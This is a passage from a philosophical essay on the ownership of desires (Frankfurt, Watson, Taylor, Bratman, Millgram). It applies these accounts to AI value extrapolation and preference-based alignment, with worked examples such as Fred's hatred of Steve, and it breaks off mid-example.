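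In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson broadened his account of free will to include the capacity to examine one's values critically and change them as a result. His example was the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose conditioning might leave them with second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He conceded in a footnote that this objection to Frankfurt applies equally to his own essay. On this view, the donor's new ranking would be hers if she reached it by unimpaired practical thought. But Watson also wrote that the notion of practical thought "remains dark", and that without understanding it better, nobody can be clear about how indoctrination differs from other ways of acquiring values. An AI simulating ten years of the donor's reflection would need to draw that distinction at every step.

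Holding a person's values fixed may also mean holding some of her appetites fixed since, as Watson points out, people value some activities only because they have appetites for them. Someone who never felt hunger couldn't fully understand the value of a good dinner, and people who enjoy food would think it a loss to have no hunger and live on tasteless capsules. If an extrapolation followed a person's wish to be less at the mercy of her body, it could remove values that she would defend in her calmest moments. Fred's hatred is different, because he hopes to lose it and wouldn't miss it.

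### What Fred thinks of killing Steve

Fred judges that he should kill Steve, but he deceives himself about his reasons. Watson counts only what a person would put forward without self-deception. Without the rationalisation, all that favours the killing is Fred's hatred, which his own principle rules out as a reason. He is then like the squash player, who wants to hurt a man but sees no value in it. The killing is therefore not Fred's own on Watson's test, although it was on the strict version of Frankfurt's, and would be on Watson's if Fred's judgements counted as they stand.

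This verdict assumes that Fred's talk of protecting others is only rationalisation. Fred may care about the people Steve hurts, even if that isn't what drives him, and protecting them would then belong to his valuational system. If Steve is as dangerous as Fred says, and nobody can stop him otherwise, a Fred with perfectly accurate beliefs might still judge that someone should kill him. Watson's test depends on the reasons Fred sees for the killing, whereas Frankfurt's depends on what moves him. An AI applying Watson's test would have to investigate Steve as well as Fred.

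The two accounts also differ over sparing Steve. On Frankfurt's account, a desire to spare Steve can't be Fred's own until Fred has that desire. On Watson's, a judgement is enough. If Fred holds that people should leave one another alone unless there is good reason to do otherwise, then once the case for killing Steve has gone, he is committed to leaving Steve alone, though not to being fond of him. This is so even if he would most like to see Steve dead.

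If Fred learned the truth and dropped his principle, he would pass Frankfurt's test just by approving of his hatred. To pass Watson's, he would have to think that killing a man out of hatred is worth doing, and be prepared to defend that. This is harder, but if he managed it, the killing would be his own.

It isn't clear how much cooling a "cool moment" allows. Watson recognises that a desire can affect a person's judgement, so that he thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts and regrets it afterwards. Fred's hatred may last for years, with no calm period before or after it for comparison. An AI might have to simulate a cool moment to find out what he would think in one, and the simulated Fred would have less hatred and to that extent differ from the real one. This change is much smaller than the years of growth in Yudkowsky's story, but Watson's definition of what a person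 values *now* already refers to a slightly improved version of that person.

### Loving what one doesn't think best

Watson himself came to doubt that a person's judgements settle where that person stands. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he accepted that people can wholly embrace what they don't judge best, and that they can be estranged from their own evaluations. A retired surgeon may think it would be best to spend his mornings helping at a clinic that badly needs him, yet spend them restoring old boats, fully absorbed and without regret. A lawyer may judge that her career is the most worthwhile one open to her, but feel as she gives her reasons that she is reciting somebody else's opinion.

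Weak-willed people usually feel some conflict, or wish afterwards that they had acted otherwise. The surgeon does neither, which is evidence against calling him weak-willed, as a defender of the 1975 view might. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) quotes Watson's own diagnosis that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", although judging something good is not always connected with motivation.

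Kubala argues that people can also value what they don't believe valuable at all. His character Rafael thinks that people who watch professional sport are mostly wasting their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and feels that his frustration is entirely appropriate. Asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. He might value the excitement around the tournament and not the football. Kubala replies that the best evidence would be what Rafael does after the tournament, and that if he keeps watching and caring who wins, he probably does value football.

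An AI that extrapolated these men's values from their judgements would remove football from Rafael's life and send the surgeon to the clinic. It could be right about their considered opinions but wrong about what they love. The same problem arises with higher stakes for Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to turn in a runaway slave but can't bring himself to do it.

### Taylor's strong evaluation

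The 1982 collection that Watson edited also includes *Responsibility for Self*, in which Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. A simple weigher decides between eating now and swimming first by working out what will satisfy him most, and gives up one pleasure only because it gets in the way of another. A strong evaluator also judges desires as noble or base, brave or cowardly. He resists the impulse to run away because it is cowardly, even if he could run and still get everything else he wants. Giving in would compromise his aspiration to be a certain kind of person.

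The donor may be a strong evaluator, even though her numerical scale makes her look like a simple weigher. She may think it would be shabby to go on holiday while children fall ill, and then she gives partly because of the sort of person she thinks she would be if she went. For a strong evaluator, the wish to be a certain sort of person is part of judging what is worth doing. This gives CEV's wished-for self a firmer basis than an idle wish for charm or a musical ear would.

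Taylor's account also makes it harder to correct a person's beliefs without changing their values. He describes a man who fights his over-eating as a matter of dignity and degradation, until someone persuades him to see it as a matter of cholesterol and ill health. The man still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor holds that this is now a different desire, because he no longer wants it for the sake of self-respect. Taylor thinks that such interpretations can be more or less truthful, but that each one also partly shapes the motive it interprets. If he is right, nobody could have changed the man's beliefs about his motives without also changing his values. This problem arises with facts about a person's own motives, which the verdict on Fred depends on, but not with facts about wells and diamonds.

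Taylor argues that people who question their most basic evaluations have no fixed yardstick. They try to put into words an inarticulate sense of what is important, rather than simply choosing. He argues that Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance, faces a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If choosing created the claims, the young man could escape by declaring one of them void. So a revised value can be a person's own because it is faithful to something she hadn't managed to express before. This explains the donor's ten years of reflection better than anything in *Free Agency* does, but that faithfulness would be very hard to check, since each attempt to express what matters to her alters what she is trying to express.

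### Values and reasons in AI research

Some AI researchers have drawn a similar distinction to criticise aligning AI systems with people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference only ranks two options, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as beauty or helpfulness, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between a democracy where she would risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to finish the weighing. The model allows for this, whereas the donor's scale assumes that everything can be given a number. They also propose inferring preferences from how people would act if they were more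 thoughtful, reflective and informed, which is already a modest extrapolation.

This model describes how evaluations lead to choices. It doesn't separate the evaluations that are a person's own from those that merely influence her choices, so the man who recoils from divorce could have a procedure for evaluating it that is no different from his other procedures. The proposal doesn't need this distinction, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that stakeholders have agreed on.

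*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of ownership. It calls for "thick models of value", structured representations that would distinguish values from tastes, fads and addictions. They would also distinguish changes of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure or manipulation. In one method it describes, which draws on Taylor, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model records what they would attend to in choosing a response, such as kindness or compassion, and filters out slogans.

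Most of their criteria distinguish values from other things. A concern for honesty might be part of living well, and help people to live together, without being a value of this particular person. The criterion that bears on ownership is that a new value should be an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds it. It may correct an error or omission in the old value, or settle a conflict between two others, as respect for the person one is talking to might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. This criterion goes further than Watson's definition because it concerns change. But the donor's perspective before her ten years of reflection may differ from her perspective afterward on whether she has improved, and the criterion doesn't settle which of the two the AI should consult.

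## Bratman: standing policies about what counts as a reason

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, came to the question of ownership through the study of planning. Frankfurt's second-order volitions and Watson's valuational system describe a person at a particular time, so neither shows whether the donor's ranking after ten years of reflection is still hers. Bratman starts from the fact that people organise their lives over years. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he writes that a theory of human action must take account of the fact that people reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin and finish long projects. He proposes, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she has a standing policy of treating it as a reason.

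### Plans and policies

Plans affect later thinking in ways that desires don't. A woman can reasonably want to spend August in Norway and also want to spend it at home finishing a book, even though she knows she can't do both. But if she *intends* both, she has made a mistake. Once she has settled on Norway, she has to find the money and a ferry, she turns down invitations that clash with the trip, and she doesn't reopen the question every morning. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists the corresponding norms: plans should be consistent, people should work out the means to what they plan, and plans should be stable over time. Most plans are also partial, so she can decide in March to go to Norway and choose the route later.

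A policy is an open-ended plan that covers a kind of situation, such as not answering work email on Sundays. Some policies are about deliberation itself. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) adapts an example of Bratman's in which a hiring committee decides to give a candidate's field a lot of weight, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore academic rank. Bratman thinks individuals have such policies about their own desires, which he calls self-governing policies. Such a policy can give a desire a certain weight, always rank it below some other consideration, or exclude it.

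### Treating a desire as a reason

Suppose a manager is angry with a colleague. He may reason that he wants to get back at the colleague, that leaving him off a project would do this, and that he will therefore leave him off. He is then treating his desire for revenge as a reason. Or he may stay just as angry but choose the team by skill. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), Bratman argued that siding with a desire is, at bottom, deciding to treat it as a reason and actually doing so. In his later work, a standing policy replaces the single decision.

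Millgram lists further conditions that such a policy has to meet. It must control the person's choices and support its own role in her thinking. She can't hold it merely because it is expedient, for instance because someone is paying her to. She must also be satisfied with it, which for Bratman means, roughly, that it doesn't conflict with any of her other self-governing policies. Finally, the policy must be transparent, meaning that its content matches the role it plays in her thinking. A man whose policy is to start writing only after he has sharpened his pencils, made tea and read everything relevant may really have a policy of not writing.

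This account easily handles Frankfurt's physician, who wants to crave a drug but not to take it. He can welcome the craving and still have a policy of giving it no weight when he decides whether to take the drug.

### Why the policy is the person's own stand

Watson's objection that a second-order desire is just one more competing desire might seem to apply to policies too. Bratman replies in *Structures of Agency*, a 2007 collection of his essays, with an argument from personal identity.

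John Locke held that memory makes someone the same person she was years ago. Later philosophers in his tradition add other psychological ties, including the tie between an intention and the act that carries it out. Bratman argues that intentions create such ties by their nature. The woman's intention in March refers ahead to her own boarding of the ferry, and in August she boards to carry out that intention. Her belief that Oslo is in Norway and her liking for herring may last much longer, but neither refers to her earlier or later states of mind in this way. Self-governing policies do more than any holiday plan to tie a life together, because they affect every decision in which the relevant consideration comes up. Bratman concludes that because these policies help make her one person over time, when they guide her choice, she is guiding it. His account doesn't require an inner self to approve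 the policies.

Millgram objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. A cover holds a book together, but the words printed on it may not match the book's contents. He also describes someone who spends idle summers devising policies for how he would deliberate if he were rich, such as favouring donations to universities when they come with an embarrassing title. The daydream lasts for years and he has no wish to change it, but he knows it is only a daydream. The philosopher Franklin makes a related point with Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose craving also ties his earlier and later states together, though he is alienated from it.

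These objections show that continuity isn't enough to make an attitude authoritative. But Bratman's policies also specify what counts as a reason, which a craving doesn't do, and they regularly control decisions, which the daydream doesn't. Together, these features give an extrapolator a way to tell a settled commitment from a preference the person formed this morning, which Frankfurt's account lacks. This doesn't prove that the settled commitment is always more truly hers.

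### Fred with a policy and without one

Suppose Fred has long had the policy of giving his anger no weight in decisions about other people. An AI could follow this as an instruction on how to weigh inputs. To use made-up numbers, Fred's hatred of Steve counts 50 in favour of killing him, protecting Steve's victims counts 20 in favour, and the wrongness of killing a man counts 40 against. At face value, the reasons for killing Steve outweigh the reasons against by 70 to 40. If the AI sets the hatred to zero, as Fred's policy requires, the reasons against outweigh the reasons for by 40 to 20.

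The AI gets this result from Fred as he is, without imagining him free of hatred, so it doesn't have to justify weakening his hatred rather than his scruple. The policy is also more precise than CEV's filter, which tests whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition. Fred can exclude his anger from decisions about how to treat people and still let it count when he decides whether to leave a hunting party that cheats him.

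But Fred doesn't know he is acting out of hatred. Suppose the hatred leads him to exaggerate the danger Steve poses, so that he counts protecting the victims as 45 instead of 20. Then the killing wins by 45 to 40 even with the hatred set to zero.

Bratman discusses a similar problem in "Autonomy and Hierarchy", one of the essays in the book. He claims that a policy against treating one's desire for revenge as a reason also rules out reasoning that never mentions the desire and simply takes revenge to be justified. A reviewer of *Structures of Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts this, because wanting revenge and revenge being justified are different considerations, and a policy about the first may not apply to the second. Fred reasons only about Steve's victims, not about his own anger or revenge. If the reviewer is right, a policy about Fred's desire would not change his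 deliberation.

The policy would work if it covered any weight that comes from anger, including weight that anger adds to other considerations. Fred probably meant it this way, since hardly anyone who resolves not to act in anger intends an exception for anger that he fails to notice. The AI would then have to find out how much of the 45 is due to hatred, which is a question of fact about Fred's mind.

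In Yudkowsky's story, Fred has no such policy. He professes to believe that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, but this may be something he learned as a child that has never affected his decisions. He has no policy in favour of hatred either. He may say he has a policy of protecting the weak, but if its real function is to give his hatred a respectable outlet, it isn't transparent. So Bratman's account doesn't settle whether the killing is Fred's own, whereas Frankfurt's coarser test counted it as his own and Watson's did not. Bratman offers his account as one model of self-government and leaves room for others, so the lack of a policy doesn't prove that the killing isn't Fred's own.

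Fred's hope of becoming a being without hatred could supply what is missing. Bratman allows for "quasi-policies", such as an ideal of citizenship, that give weight to some desires and discount others much as a policy would. If Fred lets small insults pass because of the being he hopes to become, his ideal already shapes his deliberation and counts against the hatred. If he thinks of the ideal only at festivals, it doesn't yet have that role. If he has lived by a code on which an injury to his family is a decisive reason to kill, the desire to avenge such an injury is his own on Bratman's account.

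### A later self with no plan behind it

Fred's extrapolated self is hypothetical, and plans connect only actual stages of a life. Bratman (2017) describes these connections in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*. Someone decides in the morning how she will answer the questions at an evening interview. She expects her intention to last until then and to lead to her answers. She leaves some details for the evening, meaning them to fit what she has already worked out, and then fills them in and carries out the plan. Bratman compares this to several people acting together. The closest comparison is with generations of cathedral builders, because earlier builders can influence later ones but not the reverse.

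A self that an AI computes has no such connections to Fred. Fred has arranged nothing with it, and it never carries out anything he began. This matters little when the AI only works out what Fred's present policies imply, given better information. The AI is then still following Fred's policies, just as someone who calculates where the last pillar must stand is still following the builders' plan.

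It matters much more when the extrapolated Fred has new policies. A defender could appeal to continuity within the simulation, but that can't show which extrapolated Fred to follow. The simulated Fred of fifty may act on plans that the simulated Fred of forty made, and so on back to the real Fred. But Yudkowsky expects Fred's education to go differently on different runs, and each educated Fred would have an equally good chain of plans leading back to him.

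Sometimes a person's actual plans call for extrapolation. For example, a woman may have a policy of making medical decisions as she would if several specialists had explained the options to her. An AI that works out what she would decide is then filling in a plan she has made. But few people have such a policy for medicine, and fewer have one for their values as a whole. Wishing to be a better person doesn't create one, because a wish doesn't commit a person to anything.

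Planning also helps explain why predicted regret matters, and the verdict about Fred and Steve rested partly on such regret. Bratman compares two cases. In one, you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once there you will think it better to drink more. In the other, from Gregory Kavka, someone will pay you a large reward for intending to drink a toxin that will make you ill. You get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. In both cases, sticking to the intention means acting against what you think best at the time. But you won't later regret having stopped at one drink, whereas you will regret having drunk the toxin. Bratman thinks that sticking to the intention can therefore be an exercise of self-government at the party but not with the toxin. The later regret counts because your plan extends to the time when you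 will look back on what you did.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, also gives regret a role but explains the stability of intentions by self-trust, in which a person sees her earlier decision as speaking for her. Fred can't trust his extrapolated self in quite this way. He may think the extrapolated Fred is a better judge, but he hasn't already made the extrapolated Fred's decisions.

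Bratman asks how a person would look back on her choice given the factual beliefs she had when she made it. Fred's two regrets differ on this test, although Yudkowsky hoped that people would one day see them as alike. Fred regrets choosing the empty box because of a fact he didn't know, so this regret doesn't show that he failed to govern himself when he chose. His horror at wanting to kill Steve comes largely from a change in his attitudes, and on Bratman's approach it matters only if Fred has a plan that extends to the time when he would feel it. He has such a plan if he has begun trying to become someone without hatred, perhaps by asking an elder to teach him, but not if he only daydreams about it.

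### When a policy goes stale

Bratman thinks people should sometimes change their plans. He describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law because of new information. She still plans to earn a degree, which gives her life continuity, and sticking with criminal law would be mere stubbornness. Sartre's young man, by contrast, decides to stay with his mother and then decides to fight with the Free French, Charles de Gaulle's forces abroad, though his view of the conflict between the two options hasn't changed. Bratman says this switch makes him less self-governing over time, even if he keeps a general plan of giving loyalty its due, because he could have stuck with his first choice and still acted on something he values.

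This suggests a test for extrapolation: a revised policy is the person's own if she revises it under a higher policy that she keeps. Suppose Fred learns to give some weight to anger on behalf of people who can't defend themselves. If he does so because he has a standing policy of not letting his moods decide how he treats people, and has found that this anger isn't a mood, the new policy is still his.

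The test can also determine whether a change of weight is a person's own, which Watson's account left open. The weight the donor gave her holiday fell from 10 to 1 during her ten years of reflection. If she had a policy of setting aside time for her family, and none of her higher policies supported changing that policy, then the new weight isn't yet hers. But if her higher policies include both impartiality and loyalty, they can support opposite revisions.

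Millgram thinks that some of the most important revisions would fail any test of this kind. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. The professor loses his post and has to wear a star. He hears rumours about what happens to people the authorities arrest, but his supervisor tells him that things will get better. He should abandon all three policies and leave the country. Millgram stipulates that none of the professor's policies requires him to reconsider, and argues that someone who flees anyway is thinking for himself as much as anyone ever does.

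One can partly defend Bratman by saying that the professor surely also had a standing commitment to staying alive and protecting his family, which took priority over his career policies. This explains why he would flee. But the defense doesn't cover people who change their minds about what matters most, and a long extrapolation would probably include many such changes.

A policy about revising policies might help. Someone might resolve never to change how she treats people while she is drunk or lonely, and to take a new view seriously only after she has heard the case against it and slept on it. Watson wrote that the notion of practical thought remained unclear, but a policy like this would at least give an AI her own account of which ways of changing her mind count. It would exclude the pill that makes people want to murder children without the AI having to decide what a valid argument is.

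A policy is limited by what the person adopting it can foresee. Millgram considers the rule "in an emergency, stop, look and listen". The rule leaves gaps, because not every occasion for rethinking is an emergency and nobody can recognise every emergency. He also warns that even if every situation could be handled by some policy, it wouldn't follow that one policy could handle every situation. He adds that researchers at MIT's AI laboratory tried in the 1980s to get intelligence out of rules like these and failed. A person could avoid the gaps by resolving to accept whatever she would come to believe after long reflection, but that policy has so little content that it would allow almost anything. The admirer's wish to be moved by whatever moves the woman he admires has the same problem.

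Millgram concludes that people also govern themselves by responding to signals such as boredom and disappointment, from which they can learn that a policy has failed. He admits he has no full account of how this works. An AI could try to simulate how a person would respond to such signals, but Bratman's theory couldn't be used to establish that the resulting values were hers. Yet it would be strange to say that the professor's flight was less his own than his years of ignoring rumours.

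### Where judgements of value come in

Bratman points out that people's judgements of value often don't settle what to do. Someone driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco has to pick one of two freeways, and Sartre's young man can't rank his mother's needs against those of the Free French. Policies can settle such matters without any judgement that one option is better. Watson's retired surgeon restores boats although he thinks it would be best to help at the clinic. Bratman can say that the surgeon values restoring boats, as long as he has a policy of giving weight to his desire to do it. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a parent who gives more weight to her own child's welfare than to that of two other children, while believing that theirs matters more in total. The reviewer accepts that she may be rational but doesn't think Bratman has explained why, because a policy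 that goes against one's own judgement looks irrational.

Policies that go beyond a person's judgements matter for extrapolation, because more facts wouldn't replace them. An AI that had corrected all of the young man's beliefs might still find his two claims incomparable. It should then follow whatever policy he has already adopted. If he has none, there may be nothing to extrapolate, and the decision is still his.

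Policies still require some judgements of value. Millgram describes a department that resolves to ignore candidates' strengths in the history of philosophy. Its members follow the rule while believing that those strengths matter, so they are playacting. If a person adopted a policy towards his own desires in this way, it wouldn't be his own stand. It seems that he has to think the considerations his policy favours really are reasons, even if he doesn't think they deserve exactly the weight he gives them. While Fred sincerely holds his belief about hatred, he can't adopt a policy of killing out of hatred except as a pretence, even if he has never acted on that belief.

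A person may also determine their own action through a judgement, without a policy. Franklin gives the example of Kevin, a philosopher torn over how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that it would be best to devote the summer to his family, and he decides to do so. Franklin holds that Kevin determines his own action, even though it does not rest on a self-governing policy with which he is satisfied. If Franklin is right, an extrapolation that relied only on Kevin's standing policies would miss a value that had just become his.

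Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith go further in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own*, arguing that an account of acting autonomously should look at whether a person has reason to have a desire and act on it, not at whether the desire is his own. An AI that followed this advice would need a view about which reasons are good ones. It would not need one to apply Bratman's account, but on that account a man's settled policy of ignoring his victims' pain can be as much his own as another man's policy of ignoring his anger.

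## Whether each endorsement needs another behind it

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman each take some of a person's attitudes to represent where the person stands when those attitudes conflict with others. This raises the question of why those attitudes have that authority. If the answer is that the person endorses them through a further attitude, the same question applies to that one. Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt's view in 1975, and Frankfurt was still revising his answer in 1992.

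### The objection

The argument in *Free Agency* has six steps.

1. All of a person's desires are his in an obvious sense, so an account of ownership has to say what makes some of them more truly his than others.
2. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is more truly his if he has a second-order volition in its favour.
3. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
4. A person can be indifferent to a desire of any order, so he can have a second-order volition and not care whether it prevails.
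5. If he doesn't care, the volition does nothing to make the desire it favours his own.
6. A third-order volition in favour of the second-order one would also be a desire, so he could be indifferent to that too, and so on upwards.

The person must therefore either keep forming volitions without end or stop somewhere. Watson says that if stopping only means refusing to go further, the stopping place is arbitrary.

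Suppose a woman from a teetotal family wants a glass of wine and also wants not to be moved by that desire. She regards the second want much like the childhood hymns that still run through her head, and she doesn't care which desire wins. Because she has a second-order volition, she isn't a wanton about wine, but she is a wanton about the volition itself, which is just one more desire in the conflict that she is indifferent to.

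Some philosophers accept that the reasons for a belief may go on forever. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, asks why we shouldn't accept the same about desires, and answers that people who kept moving to higher-order desires would lose their sense of what they want. A simpler problem is that if the woman had infinitely many volitions, each approving of the one below, but cared about none of them, abstaining would be no more her own than before. No volition has authority just because of its order, and the regress arises when someone tries to supply that authority by adding more volitions.

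### A commitment that resounds

Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have a desire of the next order. But he thought the series could end without an arbitrary cut. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, quotes two explanations of this that Frankfurt was willing to accept. Either the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires, or it makes all questions about higher orders pointless.

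If the confirming desires follow automatically from the commitment, they can't add any authority to it. The other explanation may be true of the questions people ask themselves. A woman who has firmly sided with her desire to abstain won't wonder whether she approves of having done so. But Watson was asking why siding with the desire makes it hers when a volition alone didn't, and that question still has a point even if she never thinks of it. Norris calls Frankfurt's solutions makeshift and compares them to Russell's theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of set theory by forbidding statements that cross levels.

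Watson added that if decisive commitment is what matters, higher-order desires aren't needed. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as not drinking tonight, without forming any desire about their desires.

Decisiveness would also be a poor guide for an AI. Fred can be entirely decisive about killing Steve while he believes he is protecting others, and have doubts only when he learns more about himself.

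### Checking a sum

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his earlier account had been "terribly obscure", but he still denied that the point where endorsement stops is arbitrary. He compared siding with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always add it up again, but he can sensibly stop if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. Frankfurt thought that people can likewise stop evaluating their desires when they have no conflict or doubt. They stop by making a decision, which makes the desire fully their own.

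In *Identification*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Holton (2009) asks how confident the person has to be. Frankfurt seems to require the person to expect that accurate reviews would confirm his view, however many he made. Holton suggests that someone might identify with a belief without being sure that he will never reopen the matter, and that he might be equally unsure at every higher order.

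Confidence can also be misplaced. A man who believes that 4 times 7 is 24 multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 404. He checks it five times, gets 404 each time and stops, although the answer is 408. Frankfurt's word "accurate" excludes this man, because arithmetic settles which reviews are accurate. It is harder to say what would make a review of a desire accurate. If there is already a fact about what the person truly wants, his decision only discovers what is his own, and we still need an account of that fact. If his decision creates the fact, as Frankfurt says, earlier reviews had nothing to be accurate about, and his confidence is only a prediction that he will go on agreeing with himself.

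Fred could make that prediction about Steve with confidence. Each time he reviews his desire, he will find a wish to protect people, because he hides the hatred from himself. A defender of Frankfurt could say that these reviews don't count because they are wrong about his motive. This is a sensible requirement, and it needs no higher orders. But then whether the desire is Fred's own depends on his actual motive, which he could learn without deciding anything.

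Holton doubts that the comparison fits inner conflict, because someone with conflicting desires embraces one and makes the other an "outlaw", which is different from confirming an answer. Such decisions may also fail to make a person consistent. Suppose a woman would choose music over travel, travel over study, and study over music, and would permanently reject the loser each time. If she compares music and travel first, she rejects travel, then rejects music for study, and is left with study. If she starts with travel and study, she is left with music, and if she starts with study and music, she is left with travel. An AI that simulated her decisions could make any of the three her own by choosing the order in which she faced them.

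### Having no wish to change

By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt no longer thought that people could overcome ambivalence by an act of will. He explained identification through satisfaction, which he defined as a state in which the whole psychic system has no tendency to alter its condition. To be satisfied, a person needn't approve of anything, believe anything or intend to leave things as they are. Frankfurt left these attitudes out because the person would have to be satisfied with them too, and the regress would start again.

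Satisfaction stops the regress because the absence of a tendency isn't a desire that the person might in turn fail to endorse. Peeters quotes Bratman's description of satisfaction as a structural feature of the psychic system, which therefore doesn't add another desire to the "psychic stew".

But a tendency to change can be absent for many reasons. Bratman objected that a person may be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense only because he is exhausted or depressed. The philosopher David Velleman made a similar objection about depression, which overcomes the will and which people usually regard as alien to the sufferer.

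Suppose a man has looked after his sick father for six years. He used to be ashamed of letting his brothers decide everything, and wanted to be someone who speaks up. The shame has worn off and he has no inclination to change himself, so by Frankfurt's definition he is satisfied with his deference. Yet a month of good sleep might bring the shame back.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this. He wrote that the absence must be neither contrived nor "wantonly unselfconscious", so the satisfied person must have some understanding of himself. Peeters replies that Frankfurt elsewhere makes self-reflection depend on higher-order attitudes, and it is unclear how a mere absence could be reflective. We could require the man to have considered his deference and let it stand. That would exclude people who are too tired to think about themselves, but considering his deference and letting it stand are things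 he does, and we can ask whether he identifies with doing them. *The passivity of self-satisfaction* argues that critics have often missed Frankfurt's aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. If that was his aim, the exhausted man is an especially awkward case for him.

James Stacey Taylor (not the Taylor of strong evaluation) argues more generally in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the analysis fails because it relies on the person's attitudes towards his own desires. He proposes an objective and cognitive analysis instead.

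A simpler repair would require that the satisfaction survive a good rest. This is already a small extrapolation, and it raises the question of why the rested man's view should count over the tired man's. Most people would say it should, but the tired man might reply that six years of nursing had cured him of a foolish vanity, and that he would be sorry to have it back.

Bratman's version of satisfaction handles some of these cases. It depends on whether the person's self-governing policies conflict, not on whether he feels any pull to change. If the man still has a policy of giving his own opinion weight in family matters, but is often too tired to follow it, his habit of deferring conflicts with that policy, so he can't be satisfied with deferring. If the six years have worn away the old policy too, the conflict is gone and Bratman's condition no longer excludes him.

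### Whether Watson and Bratman escape

Watson avoids the hierarchy of desires by starting from judgements about what is worth doing. If the woman from the teetotal family thinks that staying sober is worthwhile, her judgement is about sobriety, not a desire. If asked why, she might mention her health, which is another consideration of the same kind. She may eventually run out of reasons, as anyone defending a belief does, but she never has to endorse an endorsement.

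But Watson's account needs valuing to be different from desiring. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* lecture notes point out that if valuing were second-order desiring, as Lewis held, Watson's view and Frankfurt's would converge. Watson's argument against Frankfurt would then apply to his own theory. He avoids this if valuing is judging, but a person can be as detached from a judgement as from a volition. The lawyer who feels that she is reciting someone else's opinion is as detached from her judgement about her career as the teetotaller's daughter is from her volition. Watson can't reply that the lawyer doesn't really hold the judgement, since she may act on it every working day.

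Bratman's policies don't need further policies to approve them, because their authority comes from how they organise a person's life over time, but Millgram's objection to that step still stands. So Watson and Bratman have both shifted the question from what endorses an attitude to why values or policies have authority. I would still count this as progress, because a person's thinking something worth doing, or having organised her life around it, is a much better reason to take an attitude as hers than her having a desire about it.

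### Preferences about how to improve people

Extrapolation brings the problem back, because someone has to decide which conditions count as improvements. Many fields define a person's idealised preferences as those she would have after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Matija Franklin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about what one's preferences should be. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments, and for them calm, fully informed reflection might be the wrong test. Franklin and colleagues therefore hold that we can't define a person's best interests without taking her meta-preferences into account.

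It also identifies preferences about how preferences form. A man may be glad that he loves opera but still object if he learns he got the taste from subliminal messages.

If the conditions of extrapolation are the meta-preferences of the theorist or the programmer, an outsider has set the standard for what counts as the person's improved self. The person's own meta-preferences are more of her desires, which raises Watson's question of why they should govern how all her other desires are treated. This question applies to CEV, which extrapolates people's wishes in the way they wish them to be extrapolated.

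The claim is weaker for correcting factual errors than for adding reflection or calm. Fred's desire for the diamond is reason enough to tell him where it is, even if he has no preference about being well informed. Calming him before he decides about Steve relies on his hope of losing his hatred, which raises the question about authority.

### Giving meta-preferences a weight

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had already proposed a way for an AI to handle such attitudes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI does most of the work of inferring what people want. The process produces a utility function, a single scale that ranks outcomes. This resembles the approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentist,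 which treats preferences as basic.

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, each of which compares situations in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by its intensity. The AI groups them, extends them to new situations and adds them up. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. A meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, which prevents circles, and it doesn't automatically override them. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. Franklin and colleagues agree that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference.

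Armstrong doesn't fix a formula, so suppose a meta-preference of strength *s* against a preference removes a fraction *s* of that preference's weight. Maya wants to answer work messages in the evening, with weight 60, and to leave them until morning, with weight 40. She wishes she were less driven by work, with strength 0.5. She also suspects her wishes to improve herself come from a mother who was never pleased, and wants them to count for less, with strength 0.6. But she sometimes thinks this suspicion is an excuse, and wants to discount it, with strength 0.5.

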